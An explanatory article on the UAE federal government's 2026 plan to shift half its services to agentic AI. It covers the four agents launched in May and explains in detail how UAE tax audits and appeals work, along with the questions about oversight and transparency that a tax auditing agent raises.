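# The UAE's first government AI agents: tax audits, procurement, customer service and technical support

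## The plan to move half of federal government to AI agents

On 23 April 2026, the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a plan to move half of its federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Its first products, four AI agents for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support, followed on 20 May. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own government. The plan applies to the national government's ministries and authorities, which are known as federal entities.

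### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, tools and data to carry out a task in several steps, rather than only answering a question. The UAE government calls the technology behind its plan "agentic AI", which is the use of AI agents to plan and carry out work with limited human involvement.

Neither "AI agent" nor "agentic AI" has a settled meaning. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, notes that a February 2026 report by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists around ten competing definitions. The OECD's own summary of that report, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, treats an AI agent as a system that acts on its surroundings with some autonomy, and agentic AI as several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex job and work on it over a long period with little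 supervision. UAE officials use the terms more loosely, and will call a single assistant "agentic AI".

Darous describes the loop in which most current agents work. A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives a request in ordinary words and breaks it into steps. It then uses connected tools, such as a database, a calendar or another organisation's software, and uses the result to choose the next step. Before some actions, the agent waits for the user to approve them or supply missing information. On this account, an agent differs from a plain chatbot because it can change something outside the conversation.

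When an official's computer stops working, a fixed-rule system can help if the official picks the right item from a menu. The software then sends the form to the right desk, along a route a programmer set in advance. It can't handle a fault that isn't on the menu. A chatbot can interpret a complaint typed in the official's own words and reply with advice, but the official still has to report the fault. *AI for public servants using AI agents*, guidance from Digital NSW in the Australian state of New South Wales, describes how a chatbot can also trigger an agent, which logs the incident or creates the service request. According to the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, staff then stop carrying out each step and instead design the process, supervise the outcomes and step in on unusual cases.

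The term "agent" covers both assistive and autonomous use. In assistive use, the system finds, drafts or checks something and a member of staff decides. In autonomous use, the system decides or acts without staff approving each case. The incident-logging agent could run either way, depending on whether someone has to approve each report before the agent submits it.

Official UAE descriptions of agentic AI differ in how much independence they imply. UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), a page on the federal government's web portal, says agentic AI can decide which steps a request needs and carry out "permitted actions", with human support available when needed. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who runs the plan, compared agentic AI to "an additional team member" who carries out assigned tasks, according to a report by the state news agency WAM, published as Aletihad's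 *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). In Al Bayan's *«دبي للمستقبل» تطوّر الخدمات الحكومية بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a newspaper report on a Dubai government programme, the Arabic phrase for agentic AI means roughly "assistant AI", which suggests much less independence than the English term.

### Who decides in the federal government

Six emirates formed the federation in December 1971, and a seventh, Ras Al Khaimah, joined two months later. Their hereditary rulers make up the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority. Each ruler has one vote, but substantive decisions need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, according to the UAE Government's *The Federal Supreme Council*.

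The Council elects the President from among its members. The President appoints the Prime Minister with the Council's approval and the other ministers on the Prime Minister's proposal. In practice, according to Forum of Federations' *Federal Countries*, the ruler of Abu Dhabi is always President and the ruler of Dubai is always Prime Minister. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan of Abu Dhabi has been President since May 2022, and Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum of Dubai is Prime Minister and Vice President.

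The Prime Minister chairs the Cabinet, the federal executive, which drafts federal laws and the budget, issues regulations and supervises the federal departments. According to the UAE Government's *The UAE Cabinet*, only the members and their secretary general attend the weekly meetings, where the majority decides and the Prime Minister's side prevails in a tie. The constitution makes the deliberations secret, so outsiders learn of Cabinet decisions mainly from what the government chooses to publish.

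The UAE also has a 40-member assembly, the Federal National Council. The rulers appoint half of its members and an electoral college elects the rest. The assembly can amend or reject a bill, but the constitution (Constitute's *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*, 1971) allows the President to enact it anyway once the Supreme Council has approved it. A plan backed by the President and the Prime Minister therefore faces few formal obstacles at federal level.

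The constitution also reserves certain matters to the federation, including foreign affairs, defence, federal taxes, public health, education, nationality and immigration, and leaves the rest to the emirates. Each emirate has its own administration for its powers, and the two largest run AI programmes separate from the federal plan. Abu Dhabi offers more than 1,150 public and private services through an app called TAMM and aims to be an "AI-native government" by 2027, according to the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2026). Dubai opened an accelerator in October 2026 to assess hundreds of possible uses of agentic AI across 33 of its own government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). The 50 per cent target applies only to federal entities, although news coverage often attributes all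 of these programmes to "the UAE government".

### From e-government to an AI minister

Officials present the plan as the latest stage of about twenty years of digital government, but they disagree on the early dates. Al Gergawi starts with an e-government initiative that Sheikh Mohammed launched in 2001, five years before becoming Prime Minister. The UAE Government's *Digital transformation in the UAE* also starts in 2001, but with an electronic currency called the eDirham, and dates the launch of federal e-government to 2011.

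The next stage, "smart" or mobile government, began on 22 May 2013. Sheikh Mohammed wanted people to be able to reach government services at any hour and from anywhere. *The UAE mGovernment initiative* (UAE Government) describes his objective as moving the customer service centre onto the customer's own device. UAE Pass, a national digital identity for citizens, residents and visitors, followed in late 2018. Its app let users reach federal, local and some private services with one login and sign documents from a phone (Unlock Blockchain, 2019). A later programme, Government Services 2.0, introduced what officials call proactive services, which draw on data the government already holds.

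In 2017 the government created the post of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, which it describes as the first in the world, and launched a national AI strategy that runs to 2031. Omar Sultan Al Olama holds the post, which since 2020 has also covered the digital economy and remote work.

Al Gergawi distinguishes agentic AI from all these earlier stages. E-government and mobile government changed how people reached a service and automated parts of it. He says agentic AI is meant to plan and carry out the work itself.

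### The announcement of 23 April 2026

Sheikh Mohammed announced the plan at a Cabinet meeting he chaired, and attributed it to the directives of the President. The official text is Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He gave the government two years to move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI, which he said was meant "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The project description later in the text adds "operations" to the list, and this longer version has become the usual one. It is also hard to say what counts as half of a list that mixes sectors with services.

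The plan's ambition depends mostly on the word "autonomous", which Sheikh Mohammed did not use consistently. He said that today's AI models can run a series of actions "without human intervention", but he also called AI an "executive partner to support decisions", which describes assistive use. In a blunter post on X that day, he wrote that "AI is no longer a tool" and that it "analyses, decides, executes", in the version given by Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026). Officials did not say which government decisions, if any, a system would make without staff approval, which is the most important detail for a tax assessment or a residence permit.

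The stated aims were lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services. Federal entities are to redesign their policies, processes and procedures around what AI can do. The work is to proceed in phases, with continuous assessment of performance and impact before any wider rollout. Sheikh Mohammed also promised training for all federal employees and said the government would judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopted the technology. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved policies on government records and data sharing.

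On 23 April officials gave no figures for savings or gains in speed. They published no budget or list of services and did not name an AI model or supplier.

Sheikh Mohammed said that the UAE would be the first government in the world to deploy agentic AI on a large scale across its sectors and operations. His claim is about scale, since other governments had already started. Estonia's Bürokratt initiative connects AI assistants across more than 18 government organisations. The Inter-American Development Bank calls it an early glimpse of the same shift.

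The offices that support the President and the Prime Minister share responsibility for the plan. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a Vice President and Deputy Prime Minister, oversees it. He also chairs the Presidential Court, which is the President's own office. Under him, a taskforce chaired by Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, leads the execution. Al Gergawi's ministry supports the Prime Minister, follows up on Cabinet decisions and monitors the performance of the rest of the federal government, so the taskforce's job is similar to the ministry's existing work.

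By 20 May, Al Gergawi's title had changed to chairman of the Agentic AI Project Executive Committee, while TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* calls him chairman of the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project. It is not clear whether these are successive names for the original taskforce or separate bodies. Al Olama, the AI minister, leads only the part of the plan concerned with AI technologies and data, which includes the procedures for federal entities to adopt AI assistants and the infrastructure the models run on.

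### The review of 12 May 2026

On 12 May, less than three weeks after the announcement, Al Gergawi briefed Sheikh Mohammed on progress. Al Olama and senior officials of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs attended, as did Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the Crown Prince of Dubai and a Deputy Prime Minister.

*Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, the official account from Dubai Media Office, reports little completed work. Al Gergawi said the team had begun to act on the leadership's directives by "identifying the requirements and mechanisms" for a 50 per cent shift, which is planning work and unsurprising nineteen days into a two-year programme. The rest of the account restates the aims, with added emphasis on joining up federal data. It mentions no converted services, no agents in use and no figure for how much of the target the government had reached.

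Sheikh Mohammed said that AI "now helps design programmes and policies", delivers services and supports decisions. He may well have had real systems in mind, since federal bodies were using AI before April, but he named none, and his remark does not show how much the plan had achieved.

Six days later, on 18 May, the Cabinet approved the first list of services to convert and told each ministry and federal entity to form a team for the work under its minister or head, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The four agents appeared on 20 May.

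## What was launched on 20 May 2026

The government launched the four agents at the Agentic AI Retreat at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Mohammed had promised the retreat two days earlier, when the Cabinet approved the first services to convert. According to Dubai Media Office, he said its purpose was to "develop the full transformation strategy". The government therefore launched the agents while officials were still working on that strategy.

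### The retreat

Sheikh Mohammed attended with Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the plan, and Sheikh Saif bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Minister of Interior. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, lists more than 400 ministers, federal government leaders and "media officials" in the audience. Sheikh Mohammed described them as ministers and senior officials who were shaping and carrying out the 50 per cent shift.

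Speeches and workshops took up most of the day. Al Gergawi opened by outlining the plan's structure, and Sheikh Mohammed looked over agentic AI projects that ministries and other federal entities had developed. Sultan Al Jaber, who runs the state oil company ADNOC, presented the company's agents, and Luukas Ilves, co-founder of an initiative called The Agentic State, spoke about other governments. The sixth class of a federal AI training programme also graduated.

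Sheikh Mohammed described the agents in one sentence of his statement, listing the four areas they cover. He said more about the ambition behind the work, which he called "not just a government project, but a model that will inspire the world". The National reported that Sheikh Mansour wrote on X of a "global model for the governments of the future".

The federal government had AI agents before these four, which Dubai Media Office called "the nation's first cohort of AI Agents". The Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR) had launched an agent for staff questions eight months earlier, according to its *UAE Government Launches HR AI Agent* (2025). Aletihad reported that Al Gergawi told the retreat his ministry was running around 140 agentic AI assistants on a platform called GovAI. "First" is accurate only if it means the first group launched under the April plan.

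### What officials said about each agent

The official description of each agent is a single sentence. The quoted words in the table are Dubai Media Office's.

| Agent | Task | Whom it serves | Verb used | Promised result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Sourcing procedures and workflows | Procurement teams | "supports", "streamlines" | Greater efficiency and speed |
| Tax auditing | Data verification and tax review | Not stated | "enhance" | Better compliance, quicker audits and better final outcomes |
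| Customer happiness | Access to information | Customer service staff | "empowers" | Faster responses, a better customer experience and better service |
| Technical support | IT services and system problems | Technical teams | "manages", "assists" | Business continuity and digital services that are ready for use |

"Customer happiness" is the UAE government's usual term for customer service and user satisfaction. The "service agents" mentioned in the official sentence on that agent are human staff, not software.

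None of the promised results is quantified. Al Gergawi gave numerical targets that day, including a tenfold increase in the speed of complex decisions, but they were for the plan as a whole. The better "compliance" promised from the tax agent could mean either that more taxpayers will follow the law or that auditors will follow their own procedures more closely.

### How independent the agents are

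Eight days before the launch, Dubai Media Office was still describing the plan's purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". None of the four descriptions contains the word "autonomous" or mentions any decision an agent would make.

An agent's independence can be placed on a scale of four levels. Suppose an official asks for access to another department's files:

1. Retrieving information: the system finds the rule on who may see the files, and a member of staff does everything else.
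2. Recommending: the system compares the request with the rule and suggests an answer. A member of staff decides and changes the settings.
3. Acting after approval: the system prepares the change and makes it once a member of staff has approved that request.
4. Acting alone: the system grants or refuses access, and staff see the case afterwards, if at all.

Only the level at which an agent acts alone is autonomous; the other three are assistive. An agent can work at different levels for different tasks, and its level doesn't indicate how much harm a mistake would do. When an agent acts alone, a mistake in resetting a password is much less serious than a mistake in issuing a tax penalty.

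Officials said the customer happiness agent gives service staff rapid access to information so that they can respond faster. They didn't say that it drafts replies, handles requests or talks to the public. It may do some of these things, but the published description supports only retrieval, the lowest level.

The procurement agent also looks assistive, since officials said it supports procurement teams. Its exact level is harder to judge because "optimising workflows" could cover tasks as different as finding an old contract and sending a purchase request after a manager approves it. Officials did not say that it chooses suppliers or commits public money.

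Officials said the tax auditing agent would enhance data verification and tax review, but they did not mention auditors or anyone else who would use it. Their description does not even establish whether the agent would assist a person or act alone. It could apply to a system that compares two sets of figures for an auditor or to one that closes a review by itself. This is the most serious gap in the four agents' descriptions because a tax review can result in a tax bill.

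Officials describe only the technical support agent as "managing" anything. If that means it restarts a failed service or closes a fault report unprompted, it acts alone on at least some tasks. But "IT service management" is also a common industry term for logging, sorting and tracking requests, which may be all that officials meant. In the same sentence, they describe the agent as assisting technical teams with system problems, so people remain involved in at least part of the work.

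The descriptions are therefore much more modest than the plan, and more modest than other speeches at the retreat. Al Olama, the AI minister, said agentic AI was capable of "independent thinking, planning, and execution". Al Gergawi said it could manage operations independently. The government may have chosen to begin with assistive tools and leave autonomous ones for later, or a press office may have understated what the products do. A one-sentence description in a press release is weak evidence either way, and the absence of any claim to autonomy does not establish that staff approve every action.

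### How news reports described the launch

Some outlets described the launch in the plan's language. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Deploys First AI Agents to Automate Key Government Services* reported that the agents handle complex tasks "without direct human intervention" and were "now operational". The official account makes neither claim. The same article describes the customer happiness agent as a tool that gives information to service staff, which means that humans are involved in its use.

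Part of the exaggeration in MENA Startup Digest's story came from the outlet it credits, Middle East AI News. That outlet's *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services*, which it says it wrote and edited with the help of AI, described a move to "live operational deployment" and referred to "autonomous AI execution". The article also said that the customer happiness and technical support agents would improve services across federal entities, although officials had not said where either agent was in use. It changed "compliance" to "compliance rates", which removed the ambiguity about the tax agent without any official basis. MENA Startup Digest then turned the general reference to autonomy into a statement about how all four agents work.

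Larger publications described the individual agents more carefully but still framed them as autonomous. The National defined AI agents as autonomous systems that can make decisions with limited supervision, then listed four mostly supportive jobs. An editorial in The National (2026) the same day said that a trained agent can be left to do its job "with minimal supervision". The claim is about the technology in general, but a reader could easily take it as describing the tax agent.

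Automation was another common theme. Fast Company Middle East's *UAE launches AI agents across government to automate public services* uses the word in its headline, but the article describes improving services. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Rolls Out 4 AI Agents to Speed Procurement, Audits, and Support* said that "these AI agents" were set to convert half of all government services and operations. That 50 per cent target is for the whole two-year plan, and officials never said that four agents could meet it.

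Emirates247's *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) called the agents "assistants", which made them sound less independent. The word probably comes from a literal translation of the Arabic phrase for agentic AI, since the article also refers to "dealer happiness", apparently a literal translation of an Arabic word for customers. Aletihad used the same Arabic phrase, with "Agentic AI" beside it in English, when it reported on a federal workshop in June.

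### What the government did not publish

At the launch, officials left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the agents:

- the AI model behind each agent and the company that supplied it
- the federal entity that runs each agent
- the number of staff who use it
- results of any tests before launch
- error rates
- the cost of building and running it
- whether it was a pilot or in full use

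The Federal Tax Authority (FTA) probably operates the tax auditing agent, since it audits federal taxes, and the Ministry of Finance probably operates the procurement agent, since it runs the federal purchasing platform. Officials did not confirm who operates either agent or who answers for its mistakes. The customer service and technical support agents have no obvious single owner, because any ministry may have a call centre and an IT desk. Each could be one shared system, a separate copy for each entity or a tool used by a single ministry.

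In 2025, FAHR said that it was launching a human resources agent and that the agent would serve more than 50,000 federal employees. Employees therefore knew which authority to complain to, though neither fact shows how the agent performed in tests. The government did not publish the same information about the tax agent, which could affect people outside government.

News reports disagree on whether the agents were already in use. MENA Startup Digest described them as operating, whereas The National wrote mostly in the future tense and Fast Company Middle East said the tools "will initially be introduced" in the four areas. StrongYes, a news site, reported that officials called the rollout the first practical phase of the strategy, which could describe a trial or a finished service. The official account uses the words "launched" and "initial rollout" but does not say when staff began using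 any of the four agents.

On 30 April Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, the finance minister and chairman of the FTA's board, told the authority to begin preparing for the new framework, according to maktoum.ae's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026). The tax auditing agent appeared 20 days later. Its developers may have started well before the April plan, or they may have had a first version ready within weeks. Officials have not said which, so it is hard to tell from the timing how much the agent was tested.

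When it launched the agents, the government did not publish how long audits had taken before or how often the audit agent was wrong. Later claims that audits have become faster or better will therefore also be hard to check. Middle East AI News called the agents the point at which the programme becomes "measurable", but measuring speed and quality requires those figures.

### What officials have disclosed since

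Officials have said more about AI in these areas since May, but as of early December 2026 there appear to be no published test results, error rates or costs for the four agents by name, in Arabic or English.

Three weeks after the retreat, the government held a workshop on developing and applying agentic AI for more than 300 officials and specialists from over 50 ministries and federal entities, Aletihad reported. It dealt with internal operations and public services, the two areas that the 50 per cent target now covers most directly. The workshop shows that the government was promoting agentic AI widely, but not that any of the four agents had come into wider use.

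In June the FTA's director-general, Abdulaziz Mohammed Al Mulla, listed the authority's wider uses of AI as data analysis, risk assessment, request processing and automation. He said each use moves in phases from proof of concept to full operation, according to HiDubai Focus, a Dubai business news site. This is the closest available evidence on whether the tax agent was a pilot, but Al Mulla was describing the authority's AI in general, not that agent. Gulf News' *Smart kiosks, digital invoices cut processing times in UAE’s evolving tax ecosystem* reports that the FTA uses AI to verify refund amounts and suppliers' tax registration numbers when citizens reclaim VAT on building a home. This is data verification for refunds, and nothing in the example connects it to the auditing agent.

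The Ministry of Finance won an international award the same month for its "AI-powered" purchasing platform, according to HiDubai Focus' *UAE Ministry of Finance Wins Procurement Excellence Award*. The award does not show how well the procurement agent works.

The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Integrates Generative AI into Call Centre* (2026) reports that the ministry's call centre staff resolved 97.11 per cent of enquiries at first contact in the first half of 2026. It credits generative AI, the kind that produces text, with helping the centre beat its targets. This result is not evidence that the customer happiness agent works, because the government launched that agent on 20 May. The agent could have affected at most the last six weeks of the half-year, and only if this call centre was using it.

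In October, Al Olama described an "agents control tower" for monitoring AI decisions, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). On 25 November, Aletihad reported in Arabic that the FTA had held a hackathon on agentic AI in taxation. The authority said it aimed to make tax services more efficient and proactive.

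## The tax auditing agent and how a UAE tax audit works

In a UAE tax audit, the Federal Tax Authority (FTA) inspects a taxpayer's records, data or goods to check whether the taxpayer has followed the law. The rules are in the Tax Procedures Law, available in English as UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal Decree-Law No. 28 of 2022* (2022). Officials have said the tax auditing agent will enhance "data verification and tax review", but the law has no stage called data verification. The only stage with a name like "tax review" is a taxpayer's request for the FTA to reconsider a tax bill, which is probably not what officials meant. So any account of where the agent fits into an audit, including the suggestions below, is an inference.

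The law defines a tax auditor as "any employee of the Authority" appointed to conduct an audit. Under that wording, an AI agent can help an auditor but can't be one. The law defines a tax assessment, the formal decision on how much tax someone owes, more loosely as a decision "issued by the Authority", without mentioning an employee. It therefore seems to leave more room for automating assessments than audits.

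### Who the FTA audits

The FTA collects three main taxes. VAT adds 5 per cent to the price of most goods and services, and excise tax applies to products such as tobacco and energy drinks. Corporate tax takes 9 per cent of a business's profits above AED 375,000 (about $102,000), according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's FTA launches AI tools to simplify tax filing, support taxpayers* (2025). Corporate tax took effect only in June 2023, and businesses whose financial year is the calendar year had until 30 September 2025 to file their first returns.

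The FTA had 743,000 corporate tax registrants and 587,000 VAT registrants when its board met on 30 April 2026, according to maktoum.ae. A business can have both registrations, so adding the two figures would overstate the number of taxpayers. The FTA also had 936 registered tax agents, which in UAE law are representatives who deal with the FTA on a taxpayer's behalf, not AI agents.

The number of audits is less clear. *From VAT to Corporate Tax* (2025), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, reports 93,000 inspection visits in 2024, citing the FTA's 2024 annual report and a later update. That was 135 per cent more than the year before, which implies just under 40,000 visits in 2023. But a visit is not the same as an audit, which the FTA can also carry out from its own offices. The figure also doesn't show what share of taxpayers the FTA audits or how often it finds unpaid tax.

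### From tax return to tax bill

Businesses file their returns through EmaraTax, the FTA's online platform, and are responsible for their accuracy. The FTA also receives data from other sources. For example, when a government body licenses a business, it must notify the FTA within 20 business days, which could help the FTA find businesses that should have registered for tax but didn't. "Data verification" would fit this stage well. Software could check whether the figures in a return add up or whether a supplier's tax number is genuine, and the FTA already uses AI for similar checks on some refunds.

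The FTA then chooses whom to audit. One of its official objectives is to run audits "guided by risk-based approaches", according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal Tax Authority*. This means looking for signs of likely error instead of giving every taxpayer the same chance of an audit. Alvarez & Marsal note that the FTA can still select businesses at random.

They expect the FTA to compare what a business reports for different taxes. If its VAT returns show AED 120 million in taxable sales and its corporate tax return shows AED 100 million in revenue, the FTA will probably ask why. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, a company that sells old machinery may have to charge VAT on the sale without counting the whole price as revenue.

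The agent's "tax review" could be this kind of comparison. An assistive agent would give an auditor a list of discrepancies and let the auditor decide which ones deserved an audit, while an autonomous agent would open the audit itself. Software can easily find a gap of AED 20 million, but it may need information from outside the returns to tell whether anything is wrong.

Once the FTA has chosen a business, it must normally give at least 10 business days' notice. An auditor can arrive unannounced, and close the premises for up to 72 hours, in three situations:

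- The FTA has serious grounds to suspect tax evasion.
- It has serious grounds to believe that the audit would be hindered if the premises stayed open.
- The business has received notice and tries to keep the auditor out.

The auditor needs written consent from the FTA's director-general, or someone acting for the director-general, before any such visit. Entering a home also requires a permit from the Public Prosecution. The Public Prosecution can also allow the FTA to extend a closure for a similar period.

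An agent could prepare the notices, though nothing in its official description suggests that it does. It could have more influence on surprise visits. The law does not define "serious grounds", so it is unclear whether a high risk score from a computer would justify a visit. The director-general's consent is a safeguard only if whoever gives it looks at the evidence behind the score.

The notice also affects the penalty for a mistake. A business that finds it has paid too little tax must tell the FTA through a "voluntary disclosure", and the penalty is much lower if it does so before it hears about an audit. Alvarez & Marsal give the example of a business that owes AED 100,000 in unpaid corporate tax, using penalty rates that took effect on 14 April 2026. After six months, the penalty is AED 6,000 if the business discloses the error and AED 21,000 if the FTA finds it in an audit. Neither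 figure includes the charge for late payment, which is 14 per cent a year. If an AI agent helps choose whom to audit, it also affects which businesses lose the chance to pay the lower penalty.

During the audit, the auditor can take original records or copies, as well as samples of goods and equipment. The business must help, and the FTA can fine it if it doesn't. The business can ask to see the auditor's identity card, receive a copy of the audit notice and attend any part of the audit that takes place outside the FTA. It can also get copies of the documents the FTA takes.

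Both parts of the agent's description could apply to this work. An agent could match invoices to entries in the accounts, list missing documents or compare a contract with the tax treatment in a return. This would save time on a large audit, where an auditor might otherwise check only a sample of the invoices. But an agent that misreads one type of invoice could repeat the error throughout a company's records.

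Some of the law's safeguards assume that a person does the work. An FTA employee can't take part in a case if they have a financial interest in it or if it involves a relative up to the fourth degree. These rules address human bias, but not software that treats one type of business unfairly because of the data its developers used.

After the audit, the FTA must tell the taxpayer the result. If the return was wrong, it issues a tax assessment and must notify the taxpayer within 10 business days. It must also notify the taxpayer of any administrative penalties within five business days, and these can't exceed twice the tax in question. If the FTA can't determine the true amount of tax, it may estimate it, but it must correct the estimate when relevant new information appears.

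An agent that only verifies data would stop before this point. One that "reviews" tax might calculate the amount or draft the assessment. The law doesn't expressly prevent the FTA from using software to issue the assessment. Estimated assessments would be the riskiest to automate, because the FTA uses estimates when the records don't give a clear answer.

Taxpayers can see the documents and data on which the FTA based its assessment. A separate regulation, the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Cabinet Decision No 74 of 2023* (2023), sets out the details. Its original version gave the FTA 10 business days to provide the basis for an assessment, according to Crowe's *New Executive Regulations to the Tax Procedures*. The right to see this material would probably cover an invoice an AI agent had checked. It is less clear whether it would cover a risk score or the agent's explanation for flagging the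 invoice, which a taxpayer might need to find the agent's mistake.

The FTA may also withhold a refund from a taxpayer under audit if the case meets conditions set by its board. A mistaken flag could therefore leave a business short of cash, even if the audit eventually clears it.

### How far back an audit can go

The FTA normally has five years from the end of a tax period to audit it or issue an assessment. It has 15 years in cases of tax evasion or failure to register. DLA Piper's *UAE Tax Procedures Law changes as per 1 January 2026* (2025) presents the 15-year limit as new, but the law already contained it.

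Under amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026, taxpayers now generally have five years to claim a refund, as Hadef & Partners' *Tax Procedures Law recent amendments* explains. If a taxpayer claims near the end of that period, or later under one of the exceptions, the FTA has two years from the claim to finish a related audit or issue an assessment.

Summaries by lawyers and accountants differ on whether the amendments kept an extension of the time limit for audits. Under the earlier text, the FTA had four years from the date of the audit notice to finish an audit if it notified the taxpayer before the five years ran out. ElBaghdady (2025), in *Legal Analysis Of Federal Decree-Law No. 17 Of 2025*, writes that the amendments removed this extension. But Hadef & Partners describe the refund rule as an addition to the existing exceptions. PwC's *Significant legislative updates to tax procedures,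 VAT, and excise tax laws* (2025) places that rule in the fourth clause of the article, which would leave room for the older exceptions before it. The extension therefore probably survived, though the three summaries do not settle the question.

If ElBaghdady is right, the FTA must finish auditing an ordinary 2024 corporate tax return by the end of 2029, even if the audit is already under way. ElBaghdady expects the FTA to respond with earlier audits that rely more on data. An agent that shortened audits, as officials promised, would help the FTA meet that deadline.

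### How a taxpayer can challenge the result

A taxpayer who disagrees with an assessment can challenge it in up to four stages. PwC's list of the 2026 amendments does not include any of the articles that govern these stages.

| Stage | Who decides | Time to apply | Time to decide | Payment required first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the assessment (optional) | FTA | 40 business days | 40 business days | None |
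| Reconsideration | FTA | 40 business days | 40 business days | None |
| Objection | Tax Disputes Resolution Committee | 40 business days | 20 business days | All of the tax |
| Appeal | Federal court | 40 business days | Not specified | All of the tax and at least half of the penalties |

The FTA and the committee each have another five business days to tell the taxpayer their decision. If everyone uses all the time available, getting the committee's decision takes 150 business days (about 30 weeks) without the optional review, or 235 business days (about 47 weeks) with it. Extensions can make the wait longer. Under the 2023 regulation, they could add 20 business days to a review or reconsideration and 60 to an objection, according to Crowe. The government has since amended the regulation, effective 1 April 2026. The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance announces amendments to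 Tax Procedures Executive Regulations* (2026) mentions changes to voluntary disclosures and refunds.

The FTA must give reasons for its decision on a reconsideration request, but the law does not specify how detailed they must be. It does not require reasons for the optional review. If an AI agent had influenced the assessment, the taxpayer would learn very little from "the system found an inconsistency". A useful answer would identify the figures that didn't match and explain why the difference meant more tax was due.

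An agent could also help FTA staff with these requests by summarising the file or checking new documents. But if staff used the same agent that worked on the original audit, it might repeat any mistake it made the first time. A second decision is a better check when the person making it goes back to the original records.

The committee is the first decision-maker outside the FTA. It consists of a member of the judiciary, who chairs it, and two registered tax experts. Its decision is final if the tax and penalties total no more than AED 100,000 (about $27,000). In larger cases, either the taxpayer or the FTA can go to court.

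Unless the Cabinet has changed the amount, the taxpayer must pay all of the disputed tax before the committee will accept the objection, so a company billed by mistake has to pay before anyone outside the FTA considers its case. The taxpayer must also prove that the return was accurate, except in tax evasion cases, where the FTA has the burden of proof. These rules apply whether or not the FTA used AI, but they make it more important for staff to catch an agent's mistakes before issuing a bill.

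### The AI tools the FTA already had

The FTA was working on AI for tax enforcement at least seven months before the launch. In October 2025 it exhibited several projects at GITEX Global, a technology show in Dubai. One was an "anti-tax evasion initiative" that would analyse taxpayers' behaviour and detect possible cases of evasion, according to Mid-East.Info's *Federal Tax Authority’s latest AI Projects Attract Visitors at GITEX Global 2025* (2025). Of the known projects, this one most resembles audit selection. The article describes it as involving "design and implementation", so it is unclear whether auditors were already using it, and gives no accuracy figures. Officials have not said whether the tax auditing agent developed from it.

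Two other tools are chatbots. FTAGPT explains tax law to the FTA's staff, especially those in the call centre. TARA, on the FTA's website, can explain to taxpayers how to file a corporate tax return and give them the status of their application in EmaraTax. Khaleej Times reported that it can also answer questions about the progress of a reconsideration request or objection. Both chatbots are assistive, but a wrong answer from either could still lead someone to file an incorrect return, and the taxpayer would remain responsible for it.

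The FTA also used AI to study common errors in registration, filing and payment, so that it could message taxpayers before they made the same mistakes. If the software is wrong, this burdens a taxpayer much less than an audit would, because they can ignore an unnecessary reminder but have to produce records for an unnecessary audit.

The FTA has gone furthest with automation in refunds. Gulf News reported that when a citizen builds a home, the system now generates the VAT refund request once a municipality issues a building permit or completion certificate, and the citizen then completes the remaining steps online. The article does not say whether the decision to pay is also automated. The FTA had refunded about AED 3.72 billion through the scheme by the end of March 2026.

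Tourists can reclaim VAT at self-service kiosks, which Gulf News describes as "fully automated". The average refund took one minute and ten seconds to process in the first quarter of 2026. If no employee approves the refunds, this is autonomous use, although the article does not say that the kiosks use AI. Processing a refund is also much simpler than an audit, since a tourist's claim involves a few purchases and a fixed set of rules.

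Sheikh Maktoum, the finance minister, wanted the FTA to go further. On 30 April he told it to prepare for the federal plan and described systems capable of "highly accurate decisions with unprecedented speed" across financial management. Staff would concentrate on planning, oversight and innovation, according to maktoum.ae. He did not say which tax decisions the systems would make or how accurate they would have to be before the FTA could rely on them.

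### What e-invoicing will add

Better data could improve audits more than a better AI model. A VAT return contains totals, so the FTA usually has to ask a business for the invoices behind them. Under the UAE's new electronic invoicing system, businesses will send invoices in a standard format through accredited service providers. According to Alvarez & Marsal, this will let the FTA see transaction data in real time.

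Suppose a supplier sells equipment to a business for AED 100,000 plus AED 5,000 in VAT. The supplier owes the AED 5,000 to the FTA, and the buyer can normally deduct the same amount from its own VAT bill. With an electronic record of the sale, software can check whether the supplier reported the tax and whether the buyer deducted the right amount. This is a simple form of data verification, though officials have not said that the agent will do it.

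The system covers sales between businesses and sales by businesses to government. The main dates, from UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Announces the Issuance of Two Ministerial Decisions* (2025), are:

| Date | Who starts |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Selected taxpayers, in a pilot |
| 1 January 2027 | Businesses with annual revenue of AED 50 million or more |
| 1 July 2027 | Businesses with annual revenue below AED 50 million |
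| 1 October 2027 | Government entities covered by the system |

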